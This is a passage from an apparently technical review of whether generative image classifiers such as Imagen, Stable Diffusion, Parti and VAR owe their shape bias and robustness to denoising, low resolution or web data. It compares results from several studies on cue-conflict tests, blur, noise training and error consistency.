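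Jaini and colleagues conclude from the rise in shape bias that diffusion-style training is "a crucial factor". Their accuracy results do not support the same conclusion for robustness. Training with noise leaves OOD accuracy almost unchanged, and adding noise at test time lowers it to 0.43, the same as AlexNet in the same ranking. Imagen also classifies noisy images, yet reaches 0.71. Averaging may explain part of this difference, since a diffusion classifier averages its score over many noisy copies of each image and they describe no such averaging for the ResNet.

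On clean test images, the noise-trained network has an error consistency of 0.24, slightly above Parti's 0.23 and close to Stable Diffusion's 0.26. Noise training therefore makes an ordinary network's mistakes about as human-like as theirs. Of the three generators, only Imagen scores clearly higher.

### A shorter training run

An unofficial reproduction with public code and weights gives similar results. It differs from the original mainly in training for 90 epochs instead of 300, but it also uses different software and lower numerical precision for part of the computation. Geirhos helped with the reproduction, so it is not wholly independent.

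| Measure | Original, clean test images | Reproduction, clean test images | Original, noisy test images | Reproduction, noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 57% | 51% | 78% | 73% |
| OOD accuracy | 57% | 56% | 43% | 47% |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 67.2% | – | 51.6% |

In the reproduction, the shape bias also comes with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet test images correctly. Training with noise lowers that by about nine percentage points on clean test images, and adding noise at test time lowers it by another sixteen.

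This loss makes the unchanged OOD accuracy look a little better, because a network that becomes worse at ordinary photographs normally becomes worse at unfamiliar ones too. ResNet-18, for example, a smaller network, has an ImageNet accuracy of about 70% and an OOD accuracy of only 0.52 in Jaini and colleagues' ranking. Noise training may therefore add a few points of effective robustness. But the 17 datasets include photographs with added random noise, so the network may simply have been trained on images similar to part of the test.

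### Removing fine detail only at test time

Noise mostly hides fine detail, which simpler methods can remove. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Imagen behaves like people because of its small input size of 64 × 64 pixels rather than its generative objective.

They used OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which does not model the images themselves. Without changing its weights, they shrank every benchmark image to 64 × 64 pixels, enlarged it again and had the model classify it. In a second test, they replaced the resizing with a Gaussian blur of varying width. In a third, they learned a filter that strengthens or weakens each spatial frequency to make the model's errors as human-like as possible.

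| Classifier | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unaltered images | 60% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images reduced to 64 × 64 | 91% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blur with a width of 2.5 pixels | 96% | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 95% | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| People, average | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |

With the best blur, OpenCLIP matches the average person in both shape bias and accuracy, and its errors are more human-like than Imagen's. On a 224-pixel image, this blur halves the contrast of patterns that repeat 17 times across the width. It leaves only 8% of the contrast at 32 cycles, the finest pattern Imagen's input can hold, so it removes more detail than Imagen's resizing does.

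The 64 × 64 result is the most convincing of the three because Imagen's design fixed that size in advance. Wolff and colleagues picked the blur width that gave the highest error consistency on the benchmark and fitted the learned filter to human answers on the test images, so both scores may be somewhat too high.

Wolff and colleagues also tried a filter based on the contrast sensitivity function, which describes how well people see stripes of different fineness. They took the function's values from a study published in 1979, so the filter needed no fitting to the benchmark. When an image is flashed for 200 milliseconds, as in the human experiments, people see coarse stripes far better than fine ones. Filtering the images accordingly gave an error consistency of 0.365, practically the same as the best blur.

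Wolff and colleagues infer that blurring works because it removes detail that the human observers could not use. If they are right, some of the similarity between Imagen and people is specific to small, briefly shown images. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing times. With more time, people make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes depend more on lapses of attention, which makes error consistency hard to measure.

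Blur also increases shape bias in models other than OpenCLIP. A standard ResNet-101 tested on images with a blur of 3 pixels had a shape bias of 80%, slightly above the 78% of the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues trained and tested with noise. A high shape bias therefore requires neither noise nor any change in training. Shape bias rose with the strength of the blur in almost all the models, which included vision transformers and convolutional networks. Error consistency usually rose at first, then fell as the images became too blurred.

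### How far the resolution argument reaches

Wolff and colleagues conclude that Imagen's low resolution "alone suffices to explain its alignment". Their experiment shows that low resolution can produce similar scores in a different model, OpenCLIP, but not how Imagen would behave with larger images. Even at 64 × 64 pixels, OpenCLIP's shape bias is eight points below Imagen's.

The argument also does not extend easily to Stable Diffusion and Parti, which receive much larger images yet have shape biases above 90%. Both compress the image before modelling it, which may discard some texture, but Wolff and colleagues did not test that kind of compression. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result more cautiously, as partly reproducing the generative models' apparent advantage.

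The result also doesn't explain OOD accuracy. OpenCLIP was more accurate than Imagen on the unaltered images, and filtering lowered its accuracy. OpenCLIP was trained on about 2 billion captioned web images, so web-scale data remain a plausible source of its accuracy and of Imagen's.

### Why fewer correct answers can mean more human-like errors

Lower accuracy can itself raise error consistency. A model that is always right agrees with a person exactly on the images the person gets right. That is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0. Wolff and colleagues calculated that error consistency on this benchmark can reach at most 0.674, and only at an accuracy of about 0.67. Very accurate models such as ViT-22B are therefore at a disadvantage on this measure.

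Models that are much less accurate than people also have a lower maximum κ, so the noisy ResNet's low score may partly reflect its low accuracy. If a person is right on 72% of the images and a network on 57%, their κ can be at most 0.68, which happens when the person is also right on every image the network gets right. For a network that is right on 43%, the maximum is 0.45.

The ResNet-50 tested with noise reaches 40% of its maximum κ (0.18 out of 0.45), and the same network tested on clean images reaches 35% (0.24 out of 0.68). These percentages are rough because the benchmark computes κ separately for each type and strength of distortion before averaging. Still, they suggest that κ drops from 0.24 to 0.18 mostly because the network makes more mistakes, rather than because the images it gets wrong are less like the ones humans get wrong.

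### Milder noise and blur in training

Researchers had raised shape bias with noise before anyone built a diffusion classifier from a text-to-image generator. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried six ways of altering ImageNet photographs during training, each applied to half of the images. Gaussian noise had the largest effect, raising a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%. Blur raised it to 25.2%. They then combined the most useful changes step by step:

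| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Distorted colours | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops that keep at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Alterations on 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
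| 270 epochs instead of 90 | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Crops matter because the standard procedure often cuts out a small piece of the photograph, which may show plenty of fur but not the animal's outline. The final network also gave the correct shape on 38.3% of the cue-conflict images, compared with 11.7%.

The last three steps raise shape bias by 26 points but accuracy on sketches by less than one point. Most of the improvement on sketches comes from colour distortion, which has little effect on shape bias.

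In these results, longer training alone added seven points of shape bias, so some of the effect that Jaini and colleagues attribute to noise may come from training for 300 epochs. The lower shape bias in the 90-epoch reproduction fits this. Their 78% also can't be compared directly, as they do, with the 62% that Hermann and colleagues achieved with a combination of techniques, because Hermann and colleagues used the alterations only in training. The comparable figure for the noise-trained ResNet-50 is 57%.

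The strength of the noise matters a great deal. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on half of the images. Relative to the image, that is about a tenth of the median noise in Jaini and colleagues' experiment. Shape bias rose only from 21.2% to 25.8%, and accuracy on sketches from 23.7% to 25.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which heavy noise reduced, rose from 73.9% to 74.4%. The learning rate and weight decay differed between the two networks, so these small differences may not be due to the noise.

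Kihara and colleagues included the noisy network as a comparison for their method, which trains a network partly on the predictions of a second network. The second network was trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and therefore picks up edges well. Their method gave a shape bias of 37.5% and an accuracy on sketches of 28.1%, without Gaussian noise or a generative objective.

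Their adversarially trained network had a shape bias of 57.2%, about the same as Jaini and colleagues' noise-trained network on clean images, but its accuracy on sketches was 21.3%, lower than the standard network's. A classifier can therefore respond much more like people to cue-conflict images while becoming worse at recognising drawings.

A larger comparison, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It covered 48 networks that all used the ResNet-50 architecture and were trained only on ImageNet images, but with different methods. Networks with a higher shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary ImageNet test images. Shape bias did not reliably predict accuracy across corrupted images, drawings and adversarial attacks. The network that did best on ImageNet-A, the collection of especially difficult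 photographs, had a shape bias of only 17%.

Training on blurred images seems to increase error consistency less than blurring images at test time. Wolff and colleagues cite Jang and Tong (2024), whose blur-trained networks made errors that were slightly more human-like than those of standard networks, but with error consistency still well below 0.2. Wolff and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blur learns to classify blurred images and so stops failing where people fail. Training can still produce a strong shape bias, as it did in the network that imitated the development of human vision.

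### Noise followed by denoising

A diffusion model can also remove the noise before an ordinary classifier sees the image. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) adds a random amount of noise to each training photograph, runs a single denoising step, and trains the classifier to predict the original label from the result. With more noise, the denoised image looks smoother and less like the original. The diffusion model was trained only on ImageNet, so the method uses no outside images.

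The training alone had a modest effect on a ResNet-50. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, from 17.9% to 20.9% at the highest severity, and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary photographs. Accuracy on drawings and other renditions improved slightly.

Averaging at test time helped much more. Sastry and colleagues made several noised-and-denoised copies of each test image, using different amounts of noise, and averaged the classifier's predictions. This raised the standard ResNet-50's accuracy on the corrupted photographs from 17.9% to 27.1% without retraining, and the specially trained ResNet-50's to 32.2%. A diffusion classifier also averages over many noise levels, so some of its robustness to corruption may come from the averaging. The noise-trained ResNet-50 might also have done better on noisy test images if its predictions had been averaged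 over many noisy copies.

Sastry and colleagues also compared their method with adding 1.3 million pictures generated by Stable Diffusion to the training data. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and "denoising" means that their method was used in both training and testing.

| ResNet-50 | Corrupted photographs | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.9 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
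| With denoising | 32.2 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| With generated pictures | 17.6 | 49.3 | 35.5 |
| With both | 30.1 | 54.7 | 37.4 |

Denoising nearly doubles accuracy on corrupted photographs, which the generated pictures don't improve. The generated pictures help far more than denoising does with renditions and sketches. This benefit probably comes from the web images used to train Stable Diffusion, since Sastry and colleagues found that pictures from a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet did not improve robustness.

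The benchmark that Jaini and colleagues used includes both degraded photographs and images such as sketches. Noise could explain the diffusion classifiers' accuracy on the degraded photographs, and web data could explain their accuracy on the sketches and similar images, but the benchmark's average would not separate the two effects.

### Guarantees against adversarial changes

Averaging over noise can also give a mathematical guarantee against adversarial changes. In a method called randomised smoothing, an ordinary classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the most frequent label wins. If that label wins on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

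R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for instance, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. In practice p has to be estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

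The ordinary classifier has to recognise very noisy images for p to be high. Diffusion denoised smoothing, which Sastry and colleagues use to test their classifiers, solves this by running one denoising step on each noisy copy before classifying it. The diffusion model makes the guarantee stronger in practice, but the proof holds for any classifier, including a purely discriminative one. Diffusion classifiers also average over noisy copies, so a similar guarantee for them is not by itself evidence that the generative objective makes them robust.

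## Does a higher shape bias score mean more use of shape?

Training with noise raised the shape bias of Jaini and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 21% to 78%, but the network also made more mistakes on unfamiliar images. The two results are compatible because shape bias is the proportion of shape answers among those that name either the shape or the texture, which excludes all other answers.

An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose that two classifiers each see 100 cue-conflict images:

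| Invented classifier | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 60 | 24 | 16/76 = 21% |
| B | 14 | 4 | 82 | 14/18 = 78% |

B's shape bias is almost four times A's, although B outputs the shape label less often. Its score is high only because it hardly ever outputs the texture label. The counts are made up, but A's score matches that of the ResNet-50 without noise, and B's matches that of the ResNet-50 with noise. Jaini and colleagues' results table gives only the ratio, so it doesn't show whether noise made the network output the shape label more often.

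To find out, one needs the share of images on which the classifier named either cue:

shape answers / all images = shape bias × (shape answers + texture answers) / all images

Clark and Jaini measured the left-hand side directly for two of the generators and found 84.4% for Imagen and 72.5% for Stable Diffusion. Given their shape biases, these models must have named the texture on only about 1% and 5% of the images, so their high scores are not an artefact of the ratio. Clark and Jaini give no such figure for Parti.

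### How much of the image each cue fills

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape takes up only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this imbalance makes networks look more texture-biased than they are.

Wolff and Wolff began with artificial images that each combined two of ten simple features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. They trained small networks on some combinations, then tested the networks on images in which the two features indicated different classes. The networks preferred whichever feature covered more pixels. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences swapped too.

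They then altered the cue-conflict images and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them without retraining it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures using the formula above.

| Test images | Shape bias (%) | Shape or texture named (% of images) | Shape named (% of images) | Texture named (% of images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 65.8 | 14 | 52 |
| Landscape as background | 55.2 | 58.8 | 32 | 26 |
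| Blank background | 66.3 | 66.3 | 44 | 22 |
| Blank background, object at 50% size | 87.7 | 57.1 | 50 | 7 |
| Blank background, object at 25% size | 89.1 | 42.7 | 38 | 5 |

Removing the background texture was enough to turn a texture-biased network into a shape-biased one. Shrinking the object raised the score further. Wolff and Wolff's explanation is that the textured area shrinks with the square of the object's size, while the length of the outline shrinks only in proportion to the size. In the last two rows, the shape bias rises slightly while shape answers fall from 50% to 38%, so the problem in the invented example also occurs in real results.

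Geirhos and colleagues had earlier filled plain silhouettes with texture and still found a texture bias. Wolff and Wolff think this is because a silhouette lacks the contours inside the object, which style transfer preserves. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the effect of the background on a larger scale. Masking the background raised shape bias consistently and substantially across 86 models.

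Neither study tested a generative classifier, but the imbalance makes the generators' scores more impressive. A diffusion classifier adds up its errors over the whole image, so a texture that fills the background ought to count heavily, yet Imagen still chose the shape almost every time. The objection instead weakens the contrast with ordinary networks, since a ResNet-50 can score anywhere from 21% to 89% depending on how the experimenter prepares the images.

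### Whether people can recognise both cues

A preference between two cues means little if one of them is unrecognisable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

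People's high shape bias may therefore partly reflect that they can't identify the texture, and the same could be true of a generator. A score of 99% could come from a model that recognises elephant skin and still labels the image "cat", or from one that does not recognise the skin at all.

Kim and colleagues also object to restricting answers to 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which is not among the 16, and its second is "cat", the scorer records "cat", which may happen to be the correct shape. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, convolutional networks named the shape on an average of 4% of the images, compared with 20% under the restriction. Texture answers fell less, from 30% to 21%.

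This objection also applies to generative classifiers, because they can only choose among the labels supplied as prompts. Imagen's 84.4% might drop if the list also contained a few hundred other animals and objects. But people had the same 16 options, so the restriction does not favour the models.

### Testing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which each image has only one cue, shape or texture, instead of two in conflict. It has 20 categories, ten of them easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black. The texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. People classified 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images correctly.

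The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the model's ranking of all 1,000 labels. A correct label ranked first scores 1, one ranked second scores 0.5 and one ranked hundredth scores 0.01. Because each cue has its own score, a model cannot improve on shape just by getting worse at texture. The table compares four of the ResNet-50s that Kim and colleagues tested.

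| Training of the ResNet-50 | Usual shape bias | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe with mixed and altered images | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary and stylised photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias but is the worst at recognising contours. The network trained with the modern training recipe is the best at recognising them, but its shape bias is no higher than the standard network's because it also got better at recognising texture. Both measures indicate that training increased the use of shape only for the network trained on stylised photographs.

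The new benchmark also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by checking that it gave the results they expected, such as adversarial training having no effect on the preference for shape. When they used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, most of the expected effects disappeared. White contours on black are also unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so a high shape score for Imagen could simply reflect line drawings in its web data.

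Kim and colleagues did not test any generative classifiers. A diffusion classifier running at the speed Li and colleagues reported would need about 70 days on one graphics card to classify the benchmark's 6,000 images.

Another separate-cue benchmark gives more support to the usual shape bias score. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) made two versions of each photograph. To reduce texture, they smoothed the image without blurring its edges. To reduce shape, they divided it into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random part of the picture. Across 43 models, accuracy on the smoothed images had a rank correlation of 0.925 with shape bias. Because this accuracy is not a ratio of two cues, the correlation shows that models with a higher shape bias generally do recognise more objects when texture is reduced.

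Both sets of results can be right. Heinert and colleagues compared models that differ greatly in architecture and training data, and some of these models are better at recognising shape. Kim and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the training, which can suppress texture answers without improving shape recognition. The noise-trained ResNet-50 is an example of the second kind of comparison, so its higher score is weaker evidence of better shape recognition than a similar difference between unrelated models would be.

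Heinert and colleagues also compared measures for predicting a model's robustness to degraded images. Shape bias had a rank correlation of 0.793 with robustness, compared with 0.951 for average accuracy on the smoothed and shuffled images relative to accuracy on the originals. A robust model seems able to use either shape or texture when the other is missing. This may be why Parti's high shape bias does not make it accurate on unfamiliar images, but Heinert and colleagues included no generative classifier that could confirm this explanation.

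### Removing one cue at a time

A classifier may prefer a cue when cues conflict without needing it to classify ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy models and people lose when one cue is suppressed (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, 2025). They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds.

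They disrupted global shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. They disrupted local shape, meaning contours and small parts, in the same way with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

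| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape rather than texture. In their view, the texture images in the original experiment also contained colour and pieces of contour, so networks that seemed to follow texture may have followed local shape.

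The title of their paper overstates their results. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A network that relied on both cues equally would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. The standard ResNet-50 also lost 20% of its accuracy when they reduced texture, compared with 2% for people, so it depends on texture much more than people do.

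CLIP comes very close to people in every column, although its shape bias is well below theirs. So a model without a human-level shape bias can still respond to the loss of each cue much as people do. Burgert and colleagues tested convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, but no generative classifiers. Reducing texture would be an informative test of Imagen, since a model that relies on shape should lose almost no accuracy. The results of shuffling would be harder to interpret, because a model of the whole image also has to account for the artificial edges between the pieces.

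### Recognising how the parts fit together

None of these tests isolates the overall arrangement of an object's parts. A classifier could name the shape in a cue-conflict image from a single ear or wheel. Doshi and colleagues designed a stricter test with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The local detail inside the pieces is identical, so a classifier cannot use it to tell the two animals apart.

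The test has 72 pairs and nine animal categories. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly, which happens by chance 1/81 of the time, or about 1.2%. BagNets, networks that can only use small patches of an image, scored between 1% and 6%, although they classify 41% to 61% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Features at the seams between pieces are therefore not enough to solve the task.

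A standard ResNet-50 had an anagram score of 17%, and a vision transformer trained on labels scored 24%. SigLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, scored 78% with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as that transformer. Doshi and colleagues also found that three methods that raise shape bias left the anagram score almost unchanged. These were stylised training images, adversarial training, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. Across all 86 models, shape bias and the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

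Doshi and colleagues also examined DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels that did well on the anagrams. Its score fell sharply when they let each image patch exchange information only with its close neighbours in the middle layers. Blocking the close neighbours instead had little effect. Recognising the arrangement evidently depends on combining information from distant parts of the image, and suppressing texture does not provide that ability.

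The 86 models include masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, but Doshi and colleagues tested these with an ordinary classifier on top and did not compare p(x|y) between labels. A fair test of a diffusion classifier would also need anagrams from another source, because Doshi and colleagues made theirs with DeepFloyd IF, a diffusion model that, like Imagen, works on 64 × 64 pixels and uses a T5 text encoder. At every step it removed noise from both arrangements, each with its own prompt, and combined the two estimates. The pictures were therefore optimised to fit the correct prompts using a model very similar to Imagen.

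### The case for the original test

Geirhos and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They used only object and texture images that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so the networks could recognise both cues before style transfer combined them. They showed people and networks the same images and told people that no answer was right or wrong. The gap between people and ResNet-50 is therefore a real difference in behaviour, even if "texture bias" is too simple an explanation for it.

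They also published the share of all answers that matched either shape or texture, and noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. The problem with the ratio comes largely from later work that quotes it without that share.

Burgert and colleagues object that people in the cue-conflict test answered by clicking on icons, which showed the outlines of objects and may have encouraged them to look for shape. Their own experiment used written names instead, but they did not repeat the cue-conflict test that way. If the icons did encourage people to look for shape, the human score is too high. The icons would not affect the generators' scores, because the generators received text prompts.

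Error consistency is a separate check because it does not use the ratio. On the cue-conflict images, Jaini and colleagues found two clusters, with discriminative models making errors similar to one another's and generators making errors closer to people's. A classifier that avoided texture but otherwise guessed would not be expected to fail on the same images as people, so this result supports the view that the generators' shape bias reflects more than avoiding texture.

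Shape bias and error consistency can change in opposite directions. Adding noise to the test images raised the noise-trained ResNet-50's shape bias but lowered its error consistency.

### What the score reveals about a model of p(x|y)

Consider an image x with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant. If shape and texture are independent once the label is known, the generative score splits into two terms, as it did for the bird and its background in Waterbirds. The difference between log p(x|cat) and log p(x|elephant) is then S − T, where

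S = log [p(shape|cat) / p(shape|elephant)]

T = log [p(texture|elephant) / p(texture|cat)]

S is the evidence from shape and T is the evidence from texture. The classifier prefers "cat" whenever S is greater than T. This is true both of a classifier that has learned a lot about both cues (S = 10, T = 6) and of one that has learned little about shape and even less about texture (S = 2, T = 0.5).

A high shape bias shows that S usually exceeds T. When the classifier names the shape on most images, as Imagen does, S must also be large enough to beat the other 14 labels. But the score cannot show whether modelling whole images made S larger or noise made T smaller, which is the main dispute between the two explanations.

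Images with a single cue would help separate S from T, and Geirhos and colleagues' original materials already include 160 silhouettes and 48 photographs of textures. If a diffusion classifier recognised the textures but still chose the shape when the two cues conflicted, its preference could not come from an inability to recognise texture. Clark and Jaini's results suggest that diffusion classifiers do have this ability, because Imagen and Stable Diffusion recognised textures at least as well as CLIP did on DTD, a set of photographs labelled by texture.

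## Are generative classifiers that do not denoise still robust?

Autoregressive models and flow models both learn p(x|y) without denoising, so testing them is one way to separate the two explanations. Flow models use a reversible function to turn an image into numbers with a simple, known distribution. Both kinds should be robust if robustness comes from modelling whole images, but no more robust than ordinary networks if it comes from denoising.

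Li, Kumar and Pathak tested only one generative classifier that does not denoise, and it classifies text. It showed effective robustness on the CivilComments data, but comments have no fine texture for noise to hide, so the result has little bearing on images.

### Parti's shape bias

Parti's shape bias of 92% is only one point below Stable Diffusion's, so a strong preference for shape does not require Gaussian noise. But the generative objective may not be the reason, because Parti also learned from captioned web images and uses a text encoder. CLIP does too, and it has no generative objective. In tests by Jaini and colleagues using the same single prompt, CLIP came close to Parti's OOD accuracy of 0.58, and its errors were slightly more human-like, with an error consistency of 0.26 against Parti's 0.23. Web data and language could therefore account for much of Parti's performance, although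 CLIP's shape bias was lower, at 80%, and other researchers measured it at only about 60%.

Jaini and colleagues also tried Muse, a generator that fills in masked image tokens, but it classified even undistorted images at roughly chance level. They had scored each label by how close Muse's reconstruction came to the original image. When Muse could not draw a convincing airplane in place of a bottle, it left the picture almost unchanged, so "airplane" got the best score. The scoring method caused this failure. Sudakov and colleagues later scored a similar model, MaskGIT, by the probability it gave to the hidden tokens, and it classified 60.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly among 1,000 categories.

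Chang Ortega and colleagues measured the shape bias of energy-based models, another generative family, but these models are not a clear second case because the classification head of the purely generative version had never been trained. The rest of the evidence on classifiers that do not denoise is about accuracy on unfamiliar images.

### A diffusion classifier against VAR and a flow model

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, compared only models trained on ImageNet, so none used web data or a text encoder. Their own classifier builds on VAR, an autoregressive model that represents an image as a series of increasingly fine token grids and predicts each grid from the label and the coarser grids before it. Like a diffusion model, VAR works from coarse to fine, but it adds no noise.

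The improved version, A-VARC+, averages the score over slightly noisy copies of the image, uses the coarse grids to discard unlikely labels early, and starts from a VAR model with extra contrastive training. This training makes an image more probable under its correct label and less probable under a wrong one. A-VARC+ came within one percentage point of the diffusion classifier on ordinary photographs with 89 times less computation.

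The flow model, IBINN, comes from Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*. A reversible network f turns the image x into an equally long list of numbers f(x), and each label y has a Gaussian cloud in that space with its own centre μ_y. The probability of the image follows exactly:

log p(x|y) = −½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖² + log |det J(x)| + constant

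The matrix J(x) contains the derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The determinant is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the nearest centre.

Chen and colleagues tested each classifier on about 100 categories at a time. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | ImageNet-A |
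|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 2.0 |
| Diffusion classifier (DiT-XL) | 90.3 | 38.3 | 53.7 | 16.2 |
| VAR, unmodified | 83.3 | 30.6 | 36.0 | 10.3 |
| A-VARC+ | 89.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 10.0 |
| IBINN | 51.1 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 3.2 |

The diffusion classifier beats ResNet-50 on sketches by eight points, but A-VARC+ and IBINN score far below ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues infer that robustness to sketches probably comes from denoising rather than from the generative objective.

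### How far the sketch result supports that conclusion

Sampling error cannot explain the diffusion classifier's 19.7-point lead over A-VARC+. With 10 sketches for each of 100 categories, each accuracy is measured on 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two classifiers has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

However, the case for denoising depends mainly on sketches. On renditions, the diffusion classifier did worse than ResNet-50. It did much better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, but so did A-VARC+, and the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

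IBINN adds little to that case. Mackowiak and colleagues reported 67.3% for the same version of the model on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Its accuracy should have risen when Chen and colleagues gave it only 100 categories to choose from, as ResNet-50's did, but it fell to 51.1%. Mackowiak and colleagues averaged over ten crops of each image, but that normally adds only a few points, so Chen and colleagues may have prepared the images differently.

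IBINN is also only partly generative. Invertible networks trained purely to model images classify very poorly, so Mackowiak and colleagues added a term to the loss, weighted by β, that resembles the ordinary classification loss. Raising β from 1 to its limit improved accuracy from 67.3% to 76.3% but made the network much worse at modelling images. They too found that the better generalisation under dataset shift reported for simpler generative classifiers did not carry over to ImageNet.

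A-VARC+ is not a purely generative classifier either, because its contrastive training teaches it to tell labels apart. Chen and colleagues tested this training and the averaging over noisy copies separately:

| VAR classifier | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 83.3 | 36.0 |
| Averaged over 10 noisy copies | 88.3 | 40.4 |
| With contrastive training | 88.7 | 34.8 |
| With both | 89.7 | 36.0 |

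Contrastive training improves accuracy on photographs by more than five points but does not help on sketches. The drop from 36.0% to 34.8% is within sampling error, but the drop from 40.4% to 36.0% probably is not. The VAR version without contrastive training does best on sketches, and it reduces the diffusion classifier's lead from 19.7 points to 13.3.

The noise in the noisy copies is too weak to hide texture, so the gain from them doesn't support the denoising explanation, even though a diffusion classifier also averages over noise. Chen and colleagues add the noise to the compressed image just before the tokenizer picks the codebook entries. The resulting picture looks almost identical, yet 69% of its tokens change, and the score changes with them. Averaging makes the score more stable, which helps with photographs (5.0 points) as much as with sketches (4.4 points).

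A model can learn by removing noise and still fail on sketches. MeanFlow, the second denoising model in their experiment and a relative of the flow-matching models, scored 50.3% on photographs, almost the same as IBINN, but only 3.9% on sketches, compared with IBINN's 14.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that MeanFlow's training makes its error estimates unreliable.

VAR may also be a poor representative of autoregressive models. Larger versions generate better pictures but classify worse, with accuracy on photographs falling from 83.3% for the smallest version to 65.0% for the largest. According to Chen and colleagues, this happens because a strong model can predict the next grid from the earlier ones even when the label is wrong, so the label affects the score less. The first five grids contain only 55 of the 680 tokens, so more than nine tenths of the terms in the sum come from the finer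 grids.

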